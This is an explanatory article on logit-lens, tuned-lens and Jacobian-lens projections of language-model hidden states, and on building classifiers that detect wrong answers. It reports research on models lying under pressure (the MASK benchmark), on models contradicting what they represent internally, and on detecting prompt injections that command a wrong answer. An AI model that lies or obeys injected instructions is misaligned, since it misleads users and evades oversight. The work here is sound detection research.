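# Projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary to classify whether a language model's answer is true

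## What does it mean to project a hidden state onto the vocabulary?

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The network has dozens of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers, at every position in the text. Projecting a hidden state onto the vocabulary means multiplying it by the matrix that the model applies at its last step. This gives a score for every token, even when the hidden state comes from a middle layer. Researchers first used these scores to see how a prediction changes from layer to layer. Later they passed the scores to classifiers to try to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones, which can be just as fluent.

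### From text to hidden states

The pieces of text are tokens, and the fixed list of tokens that a model can read and produce is its vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, a rare surname several. The model assigns a probability to a sequence of tokens by the chain rule:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The machinery described below computes one factor of this product at a time.

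The usual design for the job is the decoder-only transformer, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in a form that suits projection well. The model starts by looking up a vector of d numbers for each token. A stack of L layers then revises these vectors. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block is the only part that moves information between positions: for a given position it computes weights over that position and the ones before it, and outputs a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those places. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives; both add to it. With the normalisation at the entrance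 to each block left out, layer ℓ does the following:

m_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ(this position and all earlier ones)

h_ℓ = m_ℓ + FeedForward_ℓ(m_ℓ)

The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position after layer ℓ is the hidden state h_ℓ. The last hidden state, h_L, is therefore the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the blocks.

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a language model predicts the next word from the hidden state at "is". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes for a Llama-type model.

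### From a hidden state to word scores

Two operations turn h_L into scores. The first is a normalisation. In the classic version, LayerNorm, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. Llama models use RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square. The second operation is multiplication by the unembedding matrix, W_U:

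z = W_U · Norm(h)

Each row of W_U belongs to one token. Multiplying that row by the normalised state, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products gives the token's logit, its unnormalised score. Many papers write the state as a row vector and place it before the matrix, so that a token's weights form a column, as in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023); the arithmetic is the same. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

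pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only differences between logits count here. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability.

W_U is a large matrix. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, so W_U has about 524 million entries in that model. The ratio of vocabulary size to hidden dimension varies widely between model families. The model sizes listed in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) work out to about 6 tokens per hidden dimension for Microsoft's Phi-medium (32,064 against 5,120) and about 111 for Google's Gemma-2B (256,128 against 2,304). All three models have more tokens than hidden dimensions, and Llama 3 8B, for example, computes all 128,000 logits from the same 4,096 numbers.

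The formula contains nothing specific to the last layer. Every hidden state has d coordinates, so h₅ fits into it as well as h₃₂ does, and *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) describes the step as treating a hidden state from any layer as if it were the last layer's output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make plain what this leaves out. In the notation used here, the model's actual logits are

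W_U · Norm(h_ℓ + everything that the later layers add)

and the projection sets the later additions to zero. The result answers a counterfactual question: which token would this model favour if its computation stopped at layer ℓ? The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the reading in 2020 as the logit lens.

### A case small enough to compute by hand

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, a hidden state with two coordinates, h = (0.3, 1), and no normalisation.

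| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (10, 0.01) | 10 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 1 = 3.01 | 0.952 |
| London | (−10, 0.01) | −10 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 1 = −2.99 | 0.002 |
| Rome | (0, −0.02) | 0 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 1 = −0.02 | 0.046 |

The exponentials of the three logits are roughly 20.29, 0.05 and 0.98. They sum to 21.32, and dividing each by the sum gives the last column. The first coordinate produces almost all of the difference between the logits, setting Paris and London 6 apart. The second coordinate is more than three times as large in h, but it shifts each logit by at most 0.02 because the rows of W_U have only tiny values in that position. Two states that differ only in the second coordinate would therefore have nearly the same logits.

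The toy case also shows why hidden states are normalised before projection. Doubling h to (0.6, 2) doubles the logits and raises the probability of Paris from 0.952 to 0.998, although the vector's direction is unchanged. RMSNorm would remove this difference because it divides out the vector's overall size. The norms of hidden states vary from layer to layer, so without normalisation a prediction could look more confident at one layer just because the vector there is longer.

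A common one-number summary of the distribution is its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely, reaching ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for three tokens and about 11.8 for 128,000. The toy distribution has an entropy of 0.20. Swapping the rows for Paris and London would not change this value, because entropy doesn't depend on which token has which probability. A confident wrong answer can therefore have the same entropy as a confident right one. Even so, *Entropy-Lens* (2025) reports that profiles of entropies carry some signal about whether a model's multiple-choice answers are correct.

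### What the classifier has to decide

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) defines the detection task the way most work on it does. The task uses questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and "Hartford". The model responds to each question, and simple rules or another language model compare the response with the known answer and label it correct or wrong. The detector must predict that label from the question, the response and the model's internal vectors, without a search engine or a second model. The known answer is used only for labeling. A detector in use never sees it, because no detector would be needed if the answer were available.

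A response usually has many tokens, so we have to choose which token's hidden state to read. The last token is the easy choice. Orgad and colleagues argue for using the tokens that carry the answer, meaning those that, if changed, would change whether the response is correct. An example is "Hartford" in a sentence that goes on to describe the city.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) divides detectors by how much of the model they can access: black-box methods use the generated text, grey-box methods also use the token probabilities from decoding, and white-box methods use the hidden states. Projecting a middle layer requires white-box access. Projecting the last layer reproduces the model's ordinary output, which a grey-box method may already have, so the technique is worth using only if the earlier layers add useful information.

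In one of their two tasks, Li and colleagues have models produce identifiers from two public catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses. They label a response as erroneous if it contains an identifier that isn't in the catalogues, so a real identifier for the wrong weakness doesn't count as an error. This is a sensible way to catch fabrication, but a detector trained on these labels learns to detect fabricated identifiers rather than errors in general.

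### Four meanings of truthfulness

Papers in this field often describe overlapping experiments as detecting truth, truthfulness, hallucination or lying. These terms cover at least four different properties, and a detector for one may not work for another.

The simplest sense of "true" is the truth of a statement, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) consider only this sense in *The Geometry of Truth*. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false regardless of who says it or why. By their definition, the exchange "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value because it contains no declarative sentence. They also don't consider whether the model followed instructions. If a model is asked for an incorrect answer and says that Paris is in Egypt, it has done as asked, but its statement is still false.

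Whether an answer is correct depends on the question as well as the response. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia and replies "Sydney is Australia's largest city", its statement is true but doesn't answer the question. Orgad and colleagues label correctness, and most detectors built on projected scores are also designed to detect it.

A response is faithful if it agrees with the text that the model was supposed to use. In an example of unfaithfulness from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a retrieved passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in the mountain ranges. A true response can also be unfaithful. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), if a passage claims that water has a smell, the response "water is odorless" is factual but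 still counts as a hallucination. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treat the source text as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same.

The word "hallucination" covers errors of both fact and faithfulness, and some researchers use it more broadly. Orgad and colleagues, who cite a count of 31 distinct frameworks for the term, apply it to every kind of error a model makes, including biases and failures of common sense. A detection score for "hallucinations" therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors were labeled as hallucinations.

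The remaining property is whether a model asserts what it internally represents as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call this honesty and separate it from accuracy. They first give a model a prompt that supplies a reason to say something false, and record its statement. Then they ask about the same claim three times in neutral wording, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and treat a consistent reply as the model's belief. They count a statement that contradicts this belief as a lie, and a belief that doesn't match the facts as inaccurate. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). Accuracy and honesty therefore don't always improve together, at least among models of early 2025 and under this kind of pressure.

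But Ren and colleagues defined "belief" in that benchmark as a pattern of answers, not a hidden state, so their test doesn't show where, or whether, a model stores a judgment of the claim. This matters for work with projections because a correctness label is the same whether a model lacks a fact or encodes it in its hidden states but contradicts it in its output. Orgad and colleagues report cases that look like the latter.

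### Probes, AUROC and teacher forcing

The main alternative to projection is the hidden-state probe, a small classifier that researchers train directly on hidden states, using labelled examples. A linear probe for Llama 3 8B has 4,096 weights and an offset. It multiplies each value in the hidden state by its weight, then adds the products and the offset to get a score for a label such as "wrong". Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, a university course page, write that a probe needs its own training and a predefined set of labels, whereas the logit lens reuses the model's own prediction head. That head was trained to predict the next token, without labels for truth.

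The contrast is weaker when the aim is to detect wrong answers, because projected scores don't show which answers are wrong, and a second classifier also has to learn that from labelled examples. *LLM Microscope* (2025) trains some classifiers on hidden states and others on logit-lens features, and compares how well they predict correctness. This tests whether projecting through W_U first helps.

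The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each answer a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold the user picks. The curve plots the share of wrong answers caught against the share of correct answers falsely flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. For example, if three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

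Because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the answers, it does not change with the proportion of wrong answers in the data, and it cannot show whether a score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent risk. It also does not show what the detector picked up on. In the identifier task, Li and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.983 for one model with a classifier that saw only which identifiers the response contained. A probe on hidden states could score very well on that data while adding almost nothing to that classifier, and their combined detector gained only 0.0016 from the hidden states. An AUROC is most informative when compared with that of a simpler method on the same answers.

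Finally, teacher forcing means running a model over a given text instead of letting it generate its own. The model processes each token as though it had produced it, and researchers collect the hidden states and the probability of every next token. This lets them test a model on sentences it would never write, and Marks and Tegmark in effect use it when they feed in lists of true and false statements. Their data also give a reason for caution about methods based on next-token scores. For statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85. With "not" inserted, the correlation was −0.63. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country was France.

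## Where did the logit lens come from, and when can its readings be trusted?

In 2020 nostalgebraist took GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released in 2019, and multiplied the hidden states of its middle layers by the unembedding matrix. In the largest version, which has 48 layers, a hidden dimension of 1,600 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this produced sensible words. GPT-2's training didn't guarantee that result, because it adjusted the last hidden state to give good predictions, while the earlier states only had to be useful to the layers after them.

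The test text was the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. After "GPT-3, an", the top tokens at earlier layers included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", an earlier layer ranked "oreceptor" first (making "autoreceptor"), and later layers corrected this to "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token went from "million" to a comma, although the text continues with "billion". The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, and somewhat later layers gave tokens that fitted only the grammar or style of the sentence. By the middle of the network, the model's final choice was usually ranked near the top, and the remaining layers mostly reordered the leading candidates.

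### Why an early readout can work

The logit lens could easily have failed on GPT-2. A network could rotate its hidden states by an arbitrary angle at every layer, compensate in its later weights, and compute exactly the same outputs as GPT-2. The logit lens would give gibberish at almost every layer of that network, even though no information had been lost.

Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why trained transformers tend not to do this. First, each block adds its output to the vector it receives, so the old coordinates persist by default and a rotation would require special weights. Second, training uses weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Ten changes of size 0.1 add 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to this penalty, while a single change of size 1 adds 1, so training tends to produce many small revisions rather than one large one. These arguments make a shared coordinate system likely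 but not certain.

One of nostalgebraist's examples pointed to a limit of the method. In a text whose second sentence repeats the phrase "when people say plasma" from the first, GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the token ranks low at the predicting position until the last layers. The word was available throughout at its earlier position, and attention could copy it from there. A low rank at one position and layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the answer.

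Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, observed a related delay when GPT-2 answered questions from several documents. When the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt, there were more layers between the one where the correct token first ranked highest and the one where the prediction stopped changing. Kongmanee also states that high lens accuracy shows that a layer encodes the answer in a form the unembedding can read, but that other methods may still be able to decode the answer when lens accuracy is low.

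### From hidden states to weights

The logit lens reads the running total in the residual stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied the same idea to the separate vectors that a feed-forward block adds to this total. They treated the block as a memory made of keys and values:

FeedForward(h) = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(h · kᵢ)

The keys kᵢ come from the block's first matrix, the values vᵢ from its second, and f is the nonlinear function between them. Each value has as many coordinates as a hidden state, so the unembedding matrix can turn values into token scores too. A layer typically has four times as many key-value pairs as hidden dimensions, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

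The 2020 experiments used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 key-value pairs per layer. For each key, Geva and her co-authors found the training passage that gave it the highest coefficient mᵢ and compared the next word in that passage with the top token of the corresponding value. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, against 0.0004 per cent for a random token. One value in layer 15 had "each" as its top token, and "each" was also the next word in 68 per cent of the 50 passages that activated its key most. The researchers called it naive to assume that all layers share one coordinate system and suggested that the lower layers might use a different one, which would explain the near-zero matches there.

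In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) worked out how these pieces affect a prediction. With normalisation left out, the projection is linear, so adding mᵢvᵢ to the hidden state adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its probability by e² ≈ 7.4 before rescaling. The team asked graduate students to look for common themes among the top 30 tokens of sampled value vectors. One vector in GPT-2 had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" among its top tokens.

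They also gave the students random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. The students linked 55.1 per cent of the top tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37 per cent in GPT-2, compared with 22.7 and 16 per cent for the random vectors. The real vectors clearly did better, but the students still found patterns in the random ones, so some of the apparent meaning in an impressive list of top tokens may be due to chance.

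The total output of a feed-forward block was much harder to read than the individual value vectors that make it up. When themes consisting of punctuation or very common words were left out, the students could assign only 19.7 per cent of the block's top tokens to a theme in the Wikipedia model and 11.8 per cent in GPT-2, which is lower than for random vectors. A block can evidently change the prediction in a measurable way even when its top tokens mean nothing to a reader. Raising the weights of ten value vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half, which is some causal evidence for the readings of individual vectors.

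*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* extends the method to all the weights, including those of the attention blocks. Write E for the matrix that takes hidden states (as rows of X) to token scores, and E′ for a matrix that reverses it, so that EE′ is the identity. Inserting EE′ into a formula changes nothing, and the attention scores between positions can then be rewritten as

X W_QK Xᵀ = (XE) (E′ W_QK E′ᵀ) (XE)ᵀ

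An attention head uses the matrix W_QK to compare two positions. The bracket in the middle has one entry for each pair of tokens, so it shows roughly which tokens attend to which. Dar and colleagues made two approximations to derive it. They used the transpose of E instead of a true inverse because they wanted to inspect only the highest-scoring tokens, and a true inverse made those tokens unrepresentative. They also ignored normalisation, reasoning that it changes a vector's length but not its direction. This is only approximately right, because LayerNorm's centring and learned weights can change the direction too.

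As a test, they took the weights of a model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, converted them to token space, and then converted them to the coordinates of another model that had never learned the task. Without further training, 30 per cent of these transplants reached 70 per cent accuracy. Most fell short of that, but the result would be hard to explain if token space had no common meaning across models.

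### Where the direct readout fails

Most of this early work used GPT-2 or models of similar size, but the logit lens's results depended heavily on the model. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and tried running early hidden states through the last layer before unembedding them, which helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues applied this extended version to the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, they saw no interpretable predictions before layer 21. With two other open models, BLOOM and the smallest OPT, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just read. An answer's rank at layer 10 could therefore reflect the input in one model and the upcoming output in another.

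The readings can also be biased where they look reasonable. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities for each token over a large sample of text and compared the result with the same average for the final output. If the lens were unbiased, it could be wrong at any given position, but its errors would cancel out over the sample. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

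D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the distributions p and q are identical, and it grows when tokens that are likely under p are unlikely under q. For GPT-Neo, it was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits.

This limits what we can infer from a probability curve across layers. Suppose the lens gives a token an average probability of 0.001 at layer 10 and 0.01 at the final layer. We would then expect a tenfold rise without looking at any particular text, so a rise of that size for a possible answer would not mean that the model had gathered evidence for it. We would need to compare the readings with the token's usual probabilities at those layers. A classifier can learn a constant bias from labelled examples, but this is harder when every question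 has a different answer token.

Belrose and colleagues traced the errors to two causes. First, the logit lens leaves out what the later layers add, and these additions may have a nonzero average that the model relies on. Second, the way hidden states represent information changes from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with very high variance appear at layer 4 and dominate any comparison between layers. With these two removed, the covariance matrices of the hidden states, which record how the coordinates vary together, are steadily less similar the farther apart the layers are. The representation often changes sharply again at the last layer. An unembedding matrix fitted to the last layer's coordinates can therefore give wrong readings for vectors from earlier layers.

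### A learned correction for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix A_ℓ and a learned vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens_ℓ(h) = W_U · Norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ stands in for the average of the missing additions, and A_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the last layer. Training starts with A_ℓ as the identity, which gives the ordinary logit lens. It adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's, while the model stays fixed. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each. For Llama 3 8B, each A_ℓ would have 4,096², or about 16.8 million, entries, roughly 3 per cent as many as a separate unembedding matrix for that layer.

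The correction greatly reduced the bias and gave the actual next token more probability on average in every model family Belrose and colleagues tested. A correction trained on one layer also worked fairly well on nearby layers. Its performance dropped more when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between similarity and loss in quality was −0.78), which supports the idea that drift was part of the problem.

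A learned map could still succeed by using patterns that the model doesn't use. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that most influenced the tuned lens. They then replaced the hidden state's component along each direction with its average value and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. However, even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model was using some information that the lens barely captured.

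Belrose and colleagues also used the readings to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. They altered multiple-choice prompts for Pythia 12B by adding a command to give a particular wrong answer, and recorded the log probabilities of the answer options at every layer. They then tested whether an outlier detector trained only on normal prompts could spot the altered ones. The table shows the detector's AUROC with each lens, next to a baseline that measured how unusual a middle layer's hidden state was without any projection.

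| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Hidden state, unprojected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens did much better than the logit lens on most tasks, but it beat the unprojected hidden state only on ARC-Challenge. Detecting the attack was also easier than finding a model's ordinary mistakes, because the attack changed the prompt itself and drove accuracy to zero on three of the tasks.

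The choice of lens can even reverse how a feature relates to prompt difficulty. Belrose and colleagues defined the prediction depth of a prompt as the layer after which the top prediction stops changing, and compared it with how late in training the model settled on its prediction for that prompt. Harder prompts should settle late on both measures. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks reported. With the logit lens, it was lower on eight of them and negative on two, at −0.10 for QNLI and −0.34 for QQP. On those two tasks, a researcher using the logit lens would have concluded that harder prompts settle in earlier layers.

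### What a tuned lens learns to predict

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, including the wrong ones, without using the correct answers. A closer match to the final output therefore does not necessarily mean a more accurate reading of what an early layer contains.

Suppose that a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with probabilities of 0.7 for Sydney, 0.2 for Canberra and 0.1 for everything else, but that the hidden state at a middle layer favours Canberra. A lens that gave 0.2 for Sydney and 0.7 for Canberra would have a loss of 0.90 bits, while a lens that matched the model's final probabilities would have a loss of zero. If such prompts are common and the middle state contains any sign of the coming mistake, training pushes the lens to use that sign. We can then predict from the lens that the model will say Sydney, but we could have learned that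 by letting the model finish.

In practice, a tuned lens doesn't copy every mistake, because it applies the same affine map to all texts and learns that map mostly from ordinary ones. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models prompts with wrongly labelled examples and asked them to classify how pairs of sentences were related. Accuracy under the tuned lens peaked at around 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last, so the lens recovered some better answers than the models finally gave. But these prompts were built to mislead, so the result doesn't show that an earlier layer holds the correct answer when a model makes an ordinary factual error.

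Both lenses have drawbacks for detecting false answers. The logit lens is not trained to match the model's final answer, but its early readings may be noise or bias. The tuned lens gives cleaner readings that stay closer to the final answer, but it is least informative about an error when it predicts that error well. It seems best suited to measuring how early a model's output became predictable.

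### Steering a model towards an answer the lens can't read

A few worked examples in a prompt can make a model do a task that it otherwise does badly. Researchers can often get the same effect without the examples by adding a "function vector" to the hidden state. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used these vectors to test the logit lens. Nadaf averaged the hidden states at the end of 15 prompts with correct examples, subtracted the average for 15 prompts without examples, and added the difference to the hidden states of new prompts at various layers and strengths. The study tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms, plurals and capital cities, for a total of 72 combinations.

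Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10 per cent at the best setting. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the correct answer's first token ranked in the top ten more than 10 per cent of the time. Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens succeeded but steering failed, and found only three such cases. Both methods succeeded in 58 cases and both failed in one. In the remaining ten, steering succeeded but the lens failed at every layer. The most striking was naming capitals with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where steering at layer 4 reached an accuracy of 0.880 and the lens never exceeded 0.056.

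The gap is less dramatic than it looks. The lens readings come from the unsteered model, and they peak at 0.056 at layer 32, the last layer, where the lens gives the model's ordinary output. The unsteered model therefore rarely had the right token in its top ten, so the low lens score isn't due to the lens failing to show an answer the model was about to give. The two scores also differ in strictness. A steered response counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens score counted only the answer's first token at a single position.

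Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, which is a more direct test, and the results depended on the model. When the instruction-tuned version of Mistral named the colours of objects, the lens's accuracy rose from 0.012 to 0.918, but for capitals on Llama it reached only 0.078. Nadaf suggests that the steering vectors add a readable answer to Mistral's hidden states, whereas in Llama they change how later layers process the prompt. That is plausible, but a steered model that answers correctly must at some point assign high scores to the answer's tokens, so part of the gap on Llama may come from which layers and positions the test covered.

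Misaligned coordinates could be another explanation, so Nadaf repeated the comparison with a simplified tuned lens. This check covered 14 steerable but unreadable cases rather than ten, and 13 remained unreadable. The exception rose from 0.047 to 0.128, just above the threshold. However, this correction was much weaker than the one Belrose and colleagues used. It could stretch and shift each coordinate but not mix coordinates, so it had 8,192 parameters per layer in Llama instead of nearly 17 million. Unlike theirs, it was trained to reproduce the whole final hidden state, including parts that hardly affect the logits. The result rules out a simple rescaling problem but not a rotation.

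For the original ten cases, Nadaf also trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the unsteered hidden states. In five cases, the network worked on inputs it had not seen in training and beat a control network trained on shuffled answers. When the instruction-tuned Gemma had to name a word's first letter, the network's top ten predictions included the right letter 91.2 per cent of the time, compared with 34.6 per cent for the control and 8.1 per cent for the logit lens. At least in these five cases, the hidden states contained information about the answer that the unembedding matrix did not reveal. These tests did not examine whether the logit lens also misses information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

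The control was essential for interpreting the object-colour scores. The network scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on all six models, but the shuffled control scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There are so few common colours that a network can do well by always listing the most frequent ones.

### Measuring what later layers do with a state

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Instead of training a map to match the final output, they measured how a small change in a hidden state affects the last layer. The Jacobian matrix of derivatives contains this information: each entry gives the effect of one coordinate of the early state on one coordinate of the final state. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts, over all positions t, and over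 all positions t′ from t onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

JacobianLens_ℓ(h) = W_U · Norm(J_ℓ h)

Setting J_ℓ to the identity turns the Jacobian lens into the logit lens. At a single position, the residual connection contributes an identity matrix to the derivative, because the early state is part of the final sum. The later layers contribute the rest, which the logit lens leaves out. The Jacobian lens includes that contribution and also effects on later positions. A high Jacobian lens score for "seven" therefore means that, averaged over many contexts, such a state makes the model more likely to say "seven" now or later, even if the next word will be something else.

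Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven", before the final layers switched to the rest of the word. They report that the tuned lens tends to skip such intermediate steps and go straight to the output, as one would expect from its training objective. They found the logit lens more useful than the tuned lens for finding these steps, though less reliable than the Jacobian lens in earlier layers. The Jacobian and logit lenses mostly agreed in the last several layers.

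Interventions give some reason to trust these readings. The team took vectors that represent concepts, such as particular sports, and split each into a part that a few Jacobian-lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. After the model had chosen an item from a category, the team replaced the first part of that item's vector with the first part of another item's vector. The new item entered the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the team swapped the remainder instead.

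The new lens also has limits. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only single-token concepts, which excludes many names. Most of the evidence comes from Claude models, whose weights are not public, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model. The directions it reads also account for at most 10 per cent of the variance of the hidden states. According to Anthropic's summary, when researchers suppressed this component, Claude lost more complex abilities but could still hold a normal conversation, and the component plays no part in recalling simple facts. A wrong answer to a question such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" could therefore arise largely outside the part of the hidden state that this lens reads best.

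## How are vocabulary projections turned into classifier features?

A classifier needs the same number of inputs for every answer, and it learns poorly from millions of inputs when it has only a few thousand labelled examples. Raw projections cause both problems, because responses differ in length and a single response token in Llama 3 8B has about 4.1 million projected logits (32 layers × 128,000 vocabulary tokens). Researchers therefore choose which token positions and layers to read, project those hidden states, reduce each projection to a few numbers, and train a classifier on those numbers. They then test the classifier on questions it has not seen.

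### Choosing positions and layers

A model predicts the first token of its answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) read the hidden state at this position in all 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Other studies read the hidden state at the last token of the answer, as *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) does for hidden-state probes. This position is less natural for vocabulary-space features, because projecting there scores the tokens that may follow the answer, such as a full stop, and the entropy of that distribution measures uncertainty about how to continue. A probe avoids this problem because its weights need not relate to the next token. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) compares reading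 before the model generates the answer with reading at the second-last token afterwards. Reading early could make it possible to stop a bad answer before a user sees it, but the classifier can then use only the question.

A third option is to average over the response tokens. *Grounding Probes* (2026) does this with hidden states, and excludes the passage and question tokens because they are the same for faithful and unfaithful responses to the same passage. With vocabulary-space features such as entropy, the result depends on whether the averaging happens before or after the feature is computed. If one position's distribution gives one token a probability of 1 and the next position's gives a different token a probability of 1, the average of the two entropies is 0, but the entropy of the averaged distribution is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

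Names often span several tokens, and a common shortcut is to track only the first one, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does. This fails when the right and wrong answers share a first token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" do if the tokenizer splits them after "New".

When researchers use teacher forcing to supply a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the hidden states up to the last prompt token are identical in both runs, because no position can attend to later ones. The entropies at that token are therefore identical too. A classifier can distinguish the two answers only by using later positions or features that look up the supplied token in the projection.

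Most detectors then use every layer, so they don't have to guess where the signal is. Before computing any features, *Semantic Gravity Wells* applies the final normalisation exactly once and checks for every prompt that the last layer reproduces the model's real output. This check catches coding mistakes such as normalising twice, but it can't show that the readings from earlier layers are meaningful. The formula in *LLM Microscope* has no normalisation step, so its readings depend on the length of the hidden state as well as its direction.

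### Keeping part of the distribution

The most direct reduction keeps only the largest probabilities. *Beyond Next Token Probabilities* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the model's output distribution at each position and keeps the top 1,000 values. It does this because vocabularies can reach a million tokens and differ between models, and because some companies reveal only a few top probabilities through their interfaces. *HALT* (2026) uses 20 log probabilities per token. Both methods use only the last layer, but the same reduction works at any depth. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) stores the top 256 tokens and their probabilities at every layer.

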